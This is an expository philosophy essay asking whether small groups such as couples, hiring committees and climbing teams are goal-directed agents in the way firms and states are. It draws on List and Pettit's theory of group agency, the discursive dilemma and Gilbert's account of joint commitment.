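# Small Human Groups as Goal-Directed Agents, Compared with Firms and States

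## What a goal-directed agent is, and which groups are in question

Group agency is the capacity of a group of people to act as a single agent, with goals of its own. Philosophers have mostly discussed it for large organisations, but in everyday speech people use verbs like "want" and "decide" for groups of all sizes, as they do for a single person. Two parents want their children to grow up bilingual. A three-person hiring committee decides to advertise a post again. A mountaineering team wants to reach the summit before the weather turns, a company decides to enter a new market, and a state wants its neighbour's troops away from the border. Which of these five groups are really agents, and which of the sentences are only shorthand for statements about the people involved?

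Many philosophers now accept that companies and states are themselves agents. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher Christian List (2015) gives as examples commercial corporations, non-governmental organisations, entire states and collegial courts, where several judges decide together. These courts can be small, since a bench of five judges is hardly bigger than a hiring committee. According to Shussett's *Group Agency*, an encyclopedia survey of the field, size matters less than how a group is structured, how its members interact and how it functions, and larger groups often have more difficulty meeting the conditions for agency.

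In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List raises the doubt that groups may not have intentions of their own. The claim that Microsoft intends to increase profits, for example, might mean only that its managers, board members or shareholders intend to. The doubt rests on a view that Shussett finds throughout analytic philosophy, that an action needs an intention, an intention is a mental state, and every mental state is in one person's brain. If all of that is right, a group cannot have an intention. List avoids this problem by starting from a general definition of an agent that doesn't mention groups, and then looking for groups that satisfy it. How people manage to build such a group is a separate, practical matter.

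### The kitchen robot

*Group Agency* (2011), by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, uses a robot as its motivating example of an agent. For example, a kitchen robot might put whatever lies on the floor into a bin. If a can has rolled under the table, the robot detects it with its camera, drives over, grips it and drops it in the bin. It then scans the floor again and stops only when the floor is clear.

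The robot's actions depend on two internal states, a representation and a goal. The representation tracks what is on the floor. It changes when the can rolls away, and it guides the wheels and gripper to the can's new position. Its function is to match the world, but it can be wrong, as when a patch of sunlight on the tiles brings the gripper down on nothing. The goal is for objects to be in the bin. It stays the same while the floor changes, and the robot keeps working until the kitchen matches it. A robot in good order corrects its representation if it doesn't match the kitchen, but rearranges the kitchen if it doesn't match the goal. Neither state produces a movement alone. If the goal were reset so that objects belonged on a shelf, the same representation of the floor would lead to a different action.

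A goal-directed agent is a system organised so that it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes, guided by its representations of the world. List divides this idea into three conditions. The system must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on its environment to pursue what motivates it in light of what it represents. Philosophers call this kind of definition functionalist because it concerns how a system works and leaves open what it is made of. Cats, bats and robots all qualify. A thermostat might too, since it has a temperature reading, a target and a switch, but List adds that little is gained by treating it as an agent when a plain mechanical explanation is available.

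A skilled puppeteer could make a puppet in the kitchen put every can in the bin, and an onlooker may see no difference. But the puppet has no states that track the cans or hold the aim. Those states are in the puppeteer's head, so the puppeteer is the agent.

A lookup table fails for a related reason. Suppose an engineer works out in advance which movement would help clear the floor for each possible arrangement of objects, and lists them all in a table. A machine then only finds the row for the current arrangement and makes the movement listed there. Nothing in the machine represents the aim of a clear floor, so the aim can't be reset. If the objects should go on a shelf instead, the engineer has to rewrite the rows.

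Both failures have human versions. A workshop where the staff do whatever the owner wants that morning resembles the puppet. A crowd of film extras, each following a card of instructions from the director, is closer to the table. But having one person in charge does not rule out group agency. As Shussett reports, List and Pettit place group agents on a range from a terrorist cell, where the group authorises many members to act for it, to a dictatorship, where it authorises one individual to decide. To judge the workshop, one would need to know what happens when the owner's private wishes conflict with the purpose of the business.

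Some philosophers would object that this puts too much weight on a system's internal workings. Daniel Dennett proposed that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" when treated as having beliefs and desires is, by definition, an intentional system, and a good enough lookup table might pass that test. List treats such predictability as evidence of agency, but holds that an agent must actually have the representing and motivating states. The robot example fits List's view better. The difference matters in practice for groups, because a group can look purposeful from outside for a while, and only a change in circumstances or in the members' minds shows whether anything in the group was keeping it directed at its goal.

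### Situational and internal robustness

A system acts reliably if it keeps pursuing its goal despite changes inside or outside the system. A machine that cleared the floor once, because of a lucky bump, would not be acting reliably.

Situational robustness is the capacity to keep pursuing a goal when circumstances change, by different means if necessary. A robot that puts cans in a bin is robust in this way if it still gets them there after someone moves the bin and leaves a chair in the way. A mountaineering team is robust in this way if, when fresh snow makes the planned ridge too dangerous, the climbers keep heading for the summit by the longer route over the glacier.

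A system is internally robust when it keeps pursuing its goal despite variation in its parts. Within limits, the robot still clears the floor when its battery runs low, one wheel grips worse than the other, or the camera image is grainy. A group's parts are people, so a group is internally robust when it keeps pursuing its goal while its members' private wishes and beliefs vary. Suppose a three-person hiring committee sets out to appoint the best teacher among the applicants. Halfway through, one member starts to hope that an old friend will get the post, and another loses faith in interviews. The committee's goal has survived these changes if it goes on comparing the candidates as teachers and offers the post to the one it judges best.

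This demand is harder for a group to meet than for a robot, because a group's members, unlike a robot's wheels, are agents themselves, with interests that may conflict with the group's. But List argues that members can disagree deeply about the group's direction, and even fight over who controls it, without this counting against its agency, as long as one still needs to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall.

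### Groups, sets and the goals of their members

A group is a collection of people that can stay the same group while its membership changes, as a choir does when a tenor retires and another joins. The shoppers in a supermarket at this moment are only a set, because exchanging one shopper for another would make it a different set. List and Pettit make the same distinction. A group need not be an agent. The residents of a street, for example, remain a group as people come and go, but they may never do anything together. A group agent is a group that is itself a goal-directed agent, in addition to the agents who belong to it.

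A pair of parents does not fit this definition well. If one parent leaves and a new partner moves in, most people would say that one couple has ended and another has begun. The family continues more easily through changes in its members, including births and deaths.

A goal that every member has is not necessarily a goal of the group. The opposing view is called the simple summative account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* states it for belief: a group holds a belief exactly when all or most of its members hold it. The same account can be given for intentions. Margaret Gilbert, one of the philosophers who founded this field, objected with the case of a philosophy department where every member thinks that eating meat is immoral, but nobody mentions it because each is afraid of the response. It would be odd to call this the department's opinion. Nor is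 it enough for members to know each other's intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* points out, people may each intend to visit the Taj Mahal, and all know this about one another, but that does not mean they intend to visit it together. Likewise, if all three members of a hiring committee want to be home by six, that might explain why their meeting is short, but getting home is not a goal of the committee.

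Conversely, each of the three members may privately favour a different candidate while the committee sets out to recruit a fourth, whom all of them can accept. List notes that in extreme cases a group can hold an attitude on some question that none of its members shares.

On List's account, joint action often helps to keep a group agent running but is not enough to create one. Two people who carry a piano downstairs have to coordinate their intentions, but he sees no need to credit the pair with beliefs and desires of its own. He treats striking workers, and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, in the same way. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people synchronise their intentions with List and Pettit's theory, and asks in the subtitle whether groups really exist.

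To judge whether a particular group is an agent, List uses an argument from explanation. If we can't explain a thing without attributing a property to it, we may provisionally take the thing to have that property. So if we can't make sense of what certain collectives do without treating them as agents, we may provisionally take them to be agents. His evidence comes from the social sciences. Economists model the firm as a rational chooser, and students of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. Nobody models the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as an agent, because doing so would explain nothing.

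The argument depends on its first premise, which fails wherever an account of the individual members explains the group's behaviour equally well. That may happen more often in a group of two or three, where an observer can follow what each person wants and says. Economists' success with firms does not establish the premise for a couple or a climbing team, so it needs separate support in those cases.

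### Agency, responsibility and consciousness

Whether a group is an agent is a separate question from whether it is morally responsible or conscious, though people often confuse the three. Comparing families and committees with firms and states as goal-directed agents requires answering only the first question.

Responsibility requires more than agency. The kitchen robot is an agent, but no one would blame it for throwing away an earring that fell on the floor. List distinguishes such agents from moral agents, which have to meet a more demanding standard. Agency and responsibility are discussed together because of cases like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found the ferry company thoroughly sloppy about safety, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the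 harm. Theorists such as Pettit would make up the shortfall by blaming the company itself. Their proposal assumes that the company is an agent, but one can accept that it is an agent without accepting that it is to blame.

The word "consciousness" has two relevant senses. In one, a group is conscious of any information it explicitly holds and can use and report, as when the FBI is aware of a fact in an investigation. List accepts that groups can have this kind of awareness. The other sense is felt experience, such as the redness of a tomato or the pain of a headache. List argues tentatively that group agents have no such experience, while Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States probably does. Ordinary opinion seems closer to List's view. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found in 2007 that people were much less willing to ascribe conscious feelings to groups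 than intentions, although a later study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggested that this intuition varies to some extent with culture. This dispute doesn't settle whether a group has goals, because the definition of an agent doesn't require experience. Deborah Tollefsen, who defends group agency, remarks that requiring consciousness would exclude groups from the start.

### Five cases and four views

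The five groups from the opening differ in many ways besides size, but they all have a decision procedure. Here that means any accepted way of deciding what the group will do, from conversation to formal voting.

- The two parents share a home and bring up children. They have no written rules and settle most things by talking, or by habit.
- The hiring committee exists for one task. Its three members discuss the applicants, vote if they cannot agree, and disband once someone has taken the job.
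- The mountaineering team has a single goal for a few weeks, and its members depend on one another for their lives. A leader may decide on the mountain, or the climbers may talk it over at each camp.
- The company has shareholders, a board, officers and written rules about who may decide what. Over the years it can replace every one of these people, and it can own property and sue in its own name.
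- The state has a legislature, courts, ministries and an army, and it may outlive all its present citizens by centuries.

Philosophers who agree on what an agent is still disagree about which of these groups are agents, and four views dominate. Pettit holds that a group becomes an agent when its members organise it to speak and reason as one, so that others can hold it to what it says. Gilbert and others require less, and count a small group as an agent if its members have jointly committed to a goal or have a way of making decisions. Michael Bratman holds that people pursue goals together through shared intention, meaning their linked intentions to do something together, and that this requires no agent besides the people themselves. Others treat agency as a matter of degree, so a couple or a climbing team might have some agency, but less than a company.

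## The view that a group must be organised to speak and reason as one

The most demanding of the four views grew out of the philosopher Peter French's 1979 argument that a company can act intentionally and can therefore bear moral responsibility for what it does. He thought a crowd couldn't, because it has no internal decision structure. A company's decision structure consists of a chart of responsibilities, which sets out the posts and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, which are usually part of company policy.

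Suppose a sales manager at a chain of bakeries tells her friends that the chain will open a shop in Lisbon. She may be determined to make this happen, but the chain hasn't decided anything yet. It decides some weeks later, when the board votes for the shop at a proper meeting, after reading the reports that company policy requires. One director voted yes in the hope of a bonus, another has a daughter in Lisbon, and a third was tired of the discussion, but the chain's reason is the one the board accepted under its own rules, which is that rents in Lisbon are low.

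Critics objected that companies often decide in ways that the organisation chart doesn't show, and that the difference French draws between companies and crowds is only one of degree. His account can meet the first objection if it looks at the procedure that people in the company actually accept, written or unwritten. It then also fits much smaller groups, such as a hiring committee of three with a chair and a rule that two votes make a decision.

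French's structure settles which decisions belong to the group, but it doesn't make them consistent. A committee that has decided both to hire an applicant and to turn her away can't act on either decision. Pettit (2023) says in *Five elements of group agency* that the organisational structure he and List require broadly matches French's. They also require the group's judgments to be consistent enough to guide its actions, and Pettit further requires that the group be able to answer for itself to others.

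### Evidence from behaviour and from dealings with a group

In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, a 2014 chapter, Pettit argues that in practice we can establish that a group is an agent only by dealing with it, directly or indirectly. People can usually tell that a cat is an agent by watching it, and we may learn something about a human being both by watching and by dealing with the person.

Behaviour alone is an unreliable guide to whether a group has an aim. Suppose the cars on a crowded road block an ambulance. Each time the ambulance driver tries another lane, the gap closes, and when she turns into a side street, cars fill that too. From a helicopter, the traffic might seem to be trying to keep her from the hospital. But the other drivers are just trying to get home, and several are also trying to make room for her. Their separate aims explain all the movements, so there is no reason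 to credit the traffic with an aim as well.

Suppose instead that the drivers' separate aims did not explain the movements. A sensible observer would look for something she had missed, such as drivers giving one another instructions by phone, rather than conclude that the traffic was an agent. If she found such instructions, her evidence of a group with a purpose would be what the drivers said to one another and then did, since the movements on the road had only given her a reason to look.

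Someone who deals with a group can question it and hold it to its answers, which an observer in the helicopter cannot do. Suppose an applicant writes to a hiring committee to ask whether the post is still open, and the chair replies on the committee's behalf that it will hold interviews in May. In May all three members turn up, including one who had wanted to wait until autumn. If nobody had turned up, the applicant could have complained to the committee and expected an explanation. Pettit calls such agents conversable. He holds that every group agent we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as individual people can, and that such a group is more than a front for its members.

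The argument shows at most that outsiders couldn't recognise a group agent that never spoke to anyone. It leaves open whether such groups exist.

### The bathers and the drowning child

The demand for organisation also excludes some groups that cooperate very well. Pettit imagines people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. They all want to save the child, but nobody is able or willing to do it alone. The obvious plan is to form a chain into the water, and each of them can see that enough others will join anyone who starts, so they form one and bring the child in. Pettit accepts that the bathers acted together, and even that one can ascribe beliefs and intentions to them as a group in this one scene, but he denies that they are a group agent.

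Pettit's reason is that the bathers have a plan for this rescue but lack what he calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". We can only guess, from what helpful people tend to do, whether they would have used a life raft if there had been one on the beach, or what they would have done if they had been out hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff edge. Nothing in the way the group is organised supports these guesses, or even guarantees that the questions have answers.

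A lifeboat crew might save the child no faster than the bathers. But the crew has a coxswain who chooses the approach, it drills for fog and heavy seas, and it replaces members who retire. One can therefore say what the crew would do on a different day, or with two of its members replaced. In Pettit's terms, a group agent has a kinematics, a settled way of updating its attitudes as circumstances change, and this has to hold up when members change their minds or new members replace them. The crew has both situational and internal robustness, and nothing about the bathers as a group provides either.

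A short-lived group can still pass this test. Pettit says that a group agent may not last long enough to update its attitudes, provided that it would have been able to. For example, a hiring committee whose first choice accepts the job never has to decide what to do after a refusal, but its members may well have had a way to decide.

The example depends on the bathers having nothing to discuss. If they had argued for two minutes about whether to launch a raft and then followed the majority, they would have had the beginnings of a decision procedure. A group of strangers can therefore move some way towards agency very quickly, and it may be hard to say how far.

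### How three consistent people can contradict themselves

Majority voting, the seemingly obvious way for a group to make plans, can cause problems even in a committee of three. Thomas Hobbes, who drew on medieval ideas about corporations, thought that people could follow the voice of their majority just as they could follow one spokesperson.

Suppose a university department has told its hiring committee to hire an applicant if and only if she is a good researcher and a good teacher. All three members accept this rule and vote as follows.

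| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Hire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member has applied the rule correctly. Yet if the committee adopts every majority verdict, it holds that the applicant is a good researcher and a good teacher, that it should hire anyone who is both, and that it should not hire her. This happens because different people make up the majorities. Ada and Chloe think well of her research, Ben and Chloe think well of her teaching, and only Chloe thinks well of both.

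The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed the problem in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat this as an instance of a general problem, the discursive dilemma. A group that lets its members' votes settle every question risks contradicting itself, so to be certain that its judgments are rational, it may sometimes have to override those votes.

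They also describe three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so each votes against the sacrifice. But each claim still has two supporters out of three. If the company reasons from its majority verdicts on the claims, it gives up the pay rise against the judgment of every worker.

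The votes don't have to take place on the same day. A political party might promise lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. If it then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier votes bear on the answer. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that openly declares its purposes. A family that has decided to save for a house and to visit relatives abroad every summer may face the same problem when the boiler breaks.

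A simple count suggests that a small group would seldom contradict itself in this way on any single decision. Paskalev (2011), in *Leviathans Welcome!*, a review of List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*, imagines a family of three deciding whether to buy a car, based on whether they need one and whether they can afford it. Each person can hold any of four combinations of views on the two questions, which gives 64 possible patterns for the family. Voting on the two questions gives a different result from voting directly on the purchase in only six of these patterns, so the chance would be about 9 percent if every pattern were equally likely. This is far lower than Paskalev's claim that the results will differ more often than not. But over ten unrelated decisions of this kind, the chance of at least one contradiction would rise to about 63 percent, so a group that wants to act consistently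 for long needs some way of dealing with the problem, even if it seldom has to use it.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that majority voting is only one of a large class of rules that can't guarantee a group will avoid the dilemma.

Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people. The agenda must contain at least two independent propositions, P and Q, together with their conjunction, "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. Whenever a proposition is on the agenda, its negation is on it too. The theorem assumes that every member's judgments are rational in three respects:

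- They are complete, which means that the member accepts either each proposition on the agenda or its negation.
- They are consistent, which means that the member never accepts both.
- They are deductively closed, which means that the member accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from the others he or she accepts.

An aggregation function is a rule that takes the judgments of all the members and yields one set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit impose three conditions on it:

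- Universal domain: the function must work for every logically possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member is rational in the sense just given.
- Anonymity: the result must stay the same if members swap their sets of judgments with one another, so that nobody's judgments have special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition must depend only on which members accept that proposition, and must depend on this in the same way for every proposition and every combination of judgments.

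The theorem states that no aggregation function satisfies these three conditions and always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of supporters matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. Among Ada, Ben and Chloe, "good researcher", "good teacher" and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "both" as well as "not both", so its judgments are inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", because it has not accepted "not both". But "both" implies "good researcher", which the group has not accepted, so its judgments are not deductively closed.

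For larger odd numbers, List and Pettit add members in pairs. One member of each pair accepts P and Q and the other rejects both, so the numbers of supporters stay equal. For even numbers, they arrange the votes so that half the members accept "P and Q" and half accept its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. A couple is the smallest such case. When two partners disagree, they have a tie, and no rule that treats both people and both answers alike can break it.

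List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" and anonymity compelling, but concede that systematicity is demanding. There is good reason to doubt systematicity, since the committee might reasonably decide on hiring in a different way from research and teaching if the hiring decision is supposed to depend on the other two. The theorem shows only that a group can't guarantee rational judgments while keeping all three conditions, not that groups can't be rational.

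### Ways out and their costs

The committee could use the premise-based procedure, voting only on research and teaching and letting the results settle whether to hire. This gives up systematicity, and the committee hires the applicant even though two of its three members oppose hiring her. In the pay rise case, the same procedure overrules everyone. It also gives members a reason to misstate their views on the premises to get the conclusion they want. Members may also disagree about what the premises are. Ben might be surer that the applicant is wrong for the department than that he has judged her research correctly, so he might want to reason from the conclusion back to the premises.

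A more flexible solution is the straw vote, which Pettit describes in *Five elements of group agency*. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes. If it is, they adopt it for the time being. Otherwise, they find the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which to give up. Ada, Ben and Chloe would notice the conflict when they voted on hiring. They could then change their verdict on the candidate's research, on her teaching or on hiring her. No formula determines which one to change, so the procedure takes time and requires members who are willing to give way. Pettit admits that they may fail to agree, in which case they fail as a group and may have to disband.

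The group could also appoint a dictator and take that person's judgments as its own, which will be consistent if the dictator's are. This gives up anonymity and most of the reason for having a committee. Pettit observes that the result might be better described as one person who has got others to serve his or her ends. A milder version gives someone authority to decide only when the votes conflict, and lets the others appeal. List and Pettit think that company directors often have a role like this, since the shareholders can still revolt.

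Some groups escape the dilemma because their members' views line up. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls this pattern unidimensional alignment. It holds when one can place the members in a row so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the majority verdicts are as consistent as that person's own. Ada, Ben and Chloe can't form such a row. Anyone who is alone in a view must stand at an end, and a row has only two ends, but Ben is alone in doubting the research, Ada in doubting the teaching and Chloe in wanting to hire. Friends who have talked things through may line up more often than strangers, but discussion doesn't guarantee it.

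Finally, a group can demand more than a simple majority. A group deciding *k* questions avoids outright contradiction if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. The committee has three questions, so it would need more than two thirds of its three members, which means all of them. But it may then reach no verdict on many questions. List and Pettit say that most groups under such a rule would be in a state of "suspended animation". Yet couples live with something like this rule. Neither partner can outvote the other, and they often leave things as they are when they can't agree.

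### What follows for small groups and crowds

A group that stays consistent must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a mind of its own. Paskalev applies this to a family that votes on whether it needs a car and whether it can afford one. If the family then acts on the results, he counts it as an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are no longer a function of its members' attitudes.

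This last claim is too strong. Under the premise-based procedure, the family's decision is still a function of its members' views on need and cost. Anyone who knew those views and the rule could work out the decision without mentioning the family's mind. The discursive dilemma refutes the simple summative account, on which the group believes what most members believe, but it does not show that explanations in terms of individuals will fail, least of all in a family of three. The straw vote supports the stronger conclusion better, because the votes leave several consistent positions open and the members have to choose one together.

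The theorem holds for any group of two or more, so small groups have the same problem as large ones, but they are often better placed to solve it. Three committee members can remember what they have decided, notice a contradiction and talk until they have removed it. On this view, the committee can qualify as a group agent if its members do this reliably and then act on the result. A large crowd in a city square can't qualify, because it has no record of earlier decisions, no way to put a question to everyone present, and no person whose answer the others would honour.

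The crowd is not a group agent because it lacks organisation. If the same people founded a party with a conference and an executive, the party could be a group agent. Large bodies need officers and written rules to do what three people can do by talking. Pettit suggests, for example, that a group might set up a committee to look for contradictions among its votes, or to work out which combinations of judgments are consistent and let the whole membership choose among them.

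### Pettit's five elements

Pettit's 2023 paper combines these demands into five elements. A group agent must pursue its goals flexibly in different situations, which the bathers fail to do. Its members must acquiesce, meaning that they knowingly play their parts and accept that others play theirs. They needn't do so willingly. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving still acquiesces in Pettit's sense.

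The members acquiesce in a voice that they authorise to speak for the group. A journalist who reports what a company wants may be wrong, but when the company's authorised voice states what the company wants, the statement makes it so, because the members are prepared to act accordingly. Unless the voice belongs to one person, the members must construct it, which they do through the straw vote and similar procedures.

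The fifth element is the capacity for commitment. If the chair tells an applicant that the committee intends to interview her in May, and it doesn't, he can't excuse the failure by saying that he was mistaken about the committee's intention, though he can still say that the committee changed its mind. If he promises the interview on the committee's behalf, he can't use that excuse either. Pettit concedes that a group agent might, strictly speaking, form without this capacity, but thinks that any group with the other four elements will inevitably have it.

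Two critics ask where this organisation comes from. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it puzzling that people could become a group agent by undertaking to reason as one, since this undertaking already looks like the act of an agent. Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, objects that a procedure alone can't make a group into an agent. Unlike a robot, which doesn't exist as an agent apart from its program, a group has to choose its procedure, and it does so in light of ends and principles it already has.

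Pettit's beach example suggests an answer to Townsend. The bathers act together without being a group agent, so the founders of a group agent could also act together, as individuals, to set it up. Three people at the first meeting of a hiring committee can agree to vote on research and teaching without the committee already being an agent. The example of the committee also partly answers Pauer-Studer, because the department gives the committee its ends. Her objection is stronger for a couple or a group of friends, because nobody gives them their ends, and what they care about may have shaped how they make decisions long before they could describe it.

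### Groups that act without a spokesperson

Many small groups act well without appointing anyone to speak for them, and some of these pose no problem for Pettit. The people of a village might keep a footpath clear for several generations, each removing fallen branches as they pass, without discussing it. The path stays open after storms, and as old villagers die and new ones arrive. But each villager's wish for a clear path explains everything that happens. If a better route became available, the village would have no way to decide to switch to it. As with the traffic around the ambulance, we have no reason to count the village as an agent in addition to its people.

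Two parents who run their household mostly by habit may each act as a spokesperson for the couple. When the mother tells a teacher that they would rather their son repeated the year, she speaks for both parents, and the father will usually either go along with it or raise the matter at home. If the two of them tell the teacher different things, they have a contradiction to repair. Pettit's examples of group agents are companies, churches, parties, trade unions, social clubs and states, not couples or families. Even so, parents who settle their differences by talking, and then keep to what either has told the school, seem to meet most of his conditions. The exception is the condition that a group's way of updating its attitudes should survive a change of members, because replacing a member usually ends a couple.

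A climbing team is harder to judge. Three people who have climbed together for years are crossing a glacier in wind too loud for speech. The leader stops at a crevasse, the second climber takes in the rope, the third moves back to hold them both, and they turn towards an easier slope. The team has changed its means and kept its goal without anyone speaking for it, even though one climber would privately like to go home. Pettit could reply that they settled their roles earlier and would talk again in the hut. He allows that a spokesperson may leave matters to routine and step in only when something goes wrong, and the climbers' conversations could serve the same purpose.

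The reply works if the climbers adjust their routines in response to what they say to one another. But these three might always have coordinated by watching each other's movements instead. Pettit accepts that ant colonies and beehives are group agents even though they have no voice, so he can't hold that every group agent needs one. He argues that human groups do, because people don't play their parts mechanically as ants do. They regard their contributions as actions for which others can hold them responsible, and he assumes that no automatic mechanism could organise them without their knowledge. But the silent climbers aren't acting automatically. Each knows what the team is doing, intentionally plays a part in it and relies on the others to play theirs. They therefore acquiesce in Pettit's sense, even though the team has no voice.

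Pettit's case is strongest for groups that have to choose between goals, reconcile decisions made at different times or make promises to outsiders, since it is hard to see how people could do these things without words. It is weaker for a small team with one fixed goal. Pettit allows that a simple agent may have only one goal, and others, including Stephanie Collins, set a less demanding test for group agency than the ability to speak as one.

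## The view that a small group with a commitment or a way of deciding is already an agent

Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, uses two people on a walk together as her model of a social group. She argues that whatever joins the walkers also joins the members of families, guilds and tribes. If she is right, a pair can have a goal of its own without a spokesperson or a voting rule, as long as the two people have committed to it together.

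### Jack and Sue

Sue Jones is walking along a road when a man in a black cloak starts walking about a foot from her. They are not walking together, and his closeness may disturb her for that reason.

Gilbert then adds to the scene. Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith and hopes that he will stay, and Jack hopes to stay, but each suspects that the other would rather be alone. Gilbert next supposes that their wishes are common knowledge, meaning roughly that they are completely out in the open between them, and even that each has told the other, "My goal is to go on walking in your company." Gilbert thinks that Sue and Jack are still not out on a walk together.

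The missing element becomes clear when Jack draws ahead of Sue. If they are on a walk together, she can call out that he will have to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to complain. If they merely know of each other's wishes, she can predict that he will slow down, and may think him inconsiderate if he doesn't, but she has no particular right to interfere with his pace. Under Gilbert's test, an account of walking together fails if two people could satisfy it and still deny that they have these rights and obligations. She argues that every account built only from personal goals fails this test, even when the goals are common knowledge.

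Now suppose Jack coughs, asks Sue whether she is Sue Jones, and asks whether she would mind if he joined her. Sue says she would like some company. According to Gilbert, this short exchange is probably enough.

### How a joint commitment works

Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015) explains what Jack and Sue have made by comparing it with a personal decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the café on a whim, because her decision still stands. Because she made the decision alone, she can cancel it alone by changing her mind.

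A joint commitment is one that people make together and that none of them can cancel alone. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's," both become committed when Lily answers, because each has then openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other, and both know it. In an exchange of promises, by contrast, each person makes a separate commitment.

In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) holds that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". They can do this without an explicit agreement. In one example, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. The two exchange pleased glances and start planning the trip, and from then on they intend to go. A group can also let one member commit the rest. If Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he says "Okay!", his later choice binds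 them both.

People intend or pursue something as a body when they act together as a single person with that goal would. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, a later lecture by Gilbert, gives the example of two people painting a spare room with one coat of paint. If one has just painted a wall, the other should not paint it again. The commitment often leaves open who does what, so the two may have to negotiate how to reach the goal, but they have already accepted the goal itself.

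If Bob walks off in the middle of the song, he breaks the commitment without ending it, since Lily made it too and has not released him. She can demand that he come back, and rebuke him if he doesn't. Gilbert argues that Lily can do this because she is a co-author of the commitment, and so helped to determine what Bob ought to do. People can set easier terms at the start. Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and fall into conversation, understand that they are walking together for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop when she likes.

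These obligations are not moral. Two burglars who have agreed to rob a house owe it to each other, in Gilbert's sense, to do their parts, although neither should demand this or comply. Having the standing to make a demand also does not make it right to do so, because a gentle question may work better.

Many people would accept that Lily has some complaint against Bob but suspect that he can end their shared intention on his own. *Intuitions about joint commitment* examines Gilbert's example of Ned and Pam, who intend to climb to the top together until Ned changes his mind. Gilbert thinks that Ned could not cancel their intention alone. Michael Bratman replies that once Ned has changed his mind, they no longer share the intention. Gilbert and Bratman may be describing different things. Pam may still have a claim on Ned, but if he has already turned back, it would be misleading to say that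 the pair is still trying to reach the top.

### Whether a plural subject is a group agent

Gilbert calls any people who are jointly committed in some way a plural subject. Halfway through their walk, Jack and Sue may have become jointly committed to more than a goal. Jack says that the weather is terrific and Sue agrees, so when their friend Jill complains of the heat, Sue can answer, "We think it's great." At each fork Jack asks Sue to choose the path, until she starts choosing without being asked and he follows. The pair now has a goal, a view of its surroundings and a way of making decisions, which correspond quite well to the states and capacities that List requires of an agent.

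The goal can also differ from what either person wants. In Gilbert's later lecture, Marta and José are walking to the bank together, but Marta privately plans to start a quarrel halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert argues that getting to the bank is still their collective goal because they remain jointly committed to it. This suggests how a small group could be internally robust. If Marta would rather be at home but keeps walking because she owes it to José, the pair keeps its goal despite a change in one member's wishes.

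But the same example shows that a joint commitment does not by itself make a goal-directed agent. Both people are looking for a way to give up, so the pair is no longer reliably heading for the bank. A joint commitment means that people ought to pursue a goal, but a group is a goal-directed agent only if it is organised so that it tends to pursue the goal. Joint commitments help to the extent that people honour them, because they dislike rebukes or don't want to let each other down. These motives are probably enough to sustain many walks and some marriages, but they depend on the people involved, and no definition of commitment can guarantee them.

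Gilbert also probably does not mean that a joint commitment creates a new agent. She denies that a new centre of consciousness arises when people commit themselves jointly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, she also rejects any entity above the individuals, and her talk of plural subjects is arguably best read as a claim about the individuals' rights and obligations. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, describes a more literal reading of the phrase, on which one mental state has two or more subjects, much as siblings share a parent. Two siblings are still only two people, and on this reading Jack and Sue could share a single goal without there being a third agent.

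The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that two-person groups, like the walkers, differ importantly from larger ones because each member knows the group will end if he or she leaves. Gilbert accepts the difference but still counts the pair as a full social group with a special character.

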